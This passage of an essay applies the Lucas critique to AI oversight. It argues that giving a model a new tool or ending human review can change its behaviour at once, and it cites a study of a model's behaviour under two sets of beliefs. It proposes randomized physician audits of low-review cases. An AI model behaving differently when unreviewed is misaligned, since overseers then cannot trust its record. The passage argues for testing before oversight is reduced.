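The more serious limitation arises when someone uses a model to choose between policies. Lucas concluded that changing coefficients are fundamental in that case, but matter only occasionally for short-term forecasts. Even a short-term forecast can fail if the policy has an immediate effect. For example, when a government announces a temporary income tax, people partly keep up their usual spending, so they immediately spend a larger share of their remaining income. Giving an AI model access to a new tool, or ending human review of its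 work, is a change of this kind, so a record from before the change may not apply even on the first day after it.

Lucas's remedy was to estimate how the coefficients change with the policy. For AI, that means measuring a model's behaviour under more than one arrangement before choosing between them. Højmark and colleagues did this on a small scale with their two sets of beliefs. A health regulator could give the system a random share of low-risk cases under the reduced level of review, have physicians check all of them afterwards, and compare the error rate with that of the fully reviewed cases.
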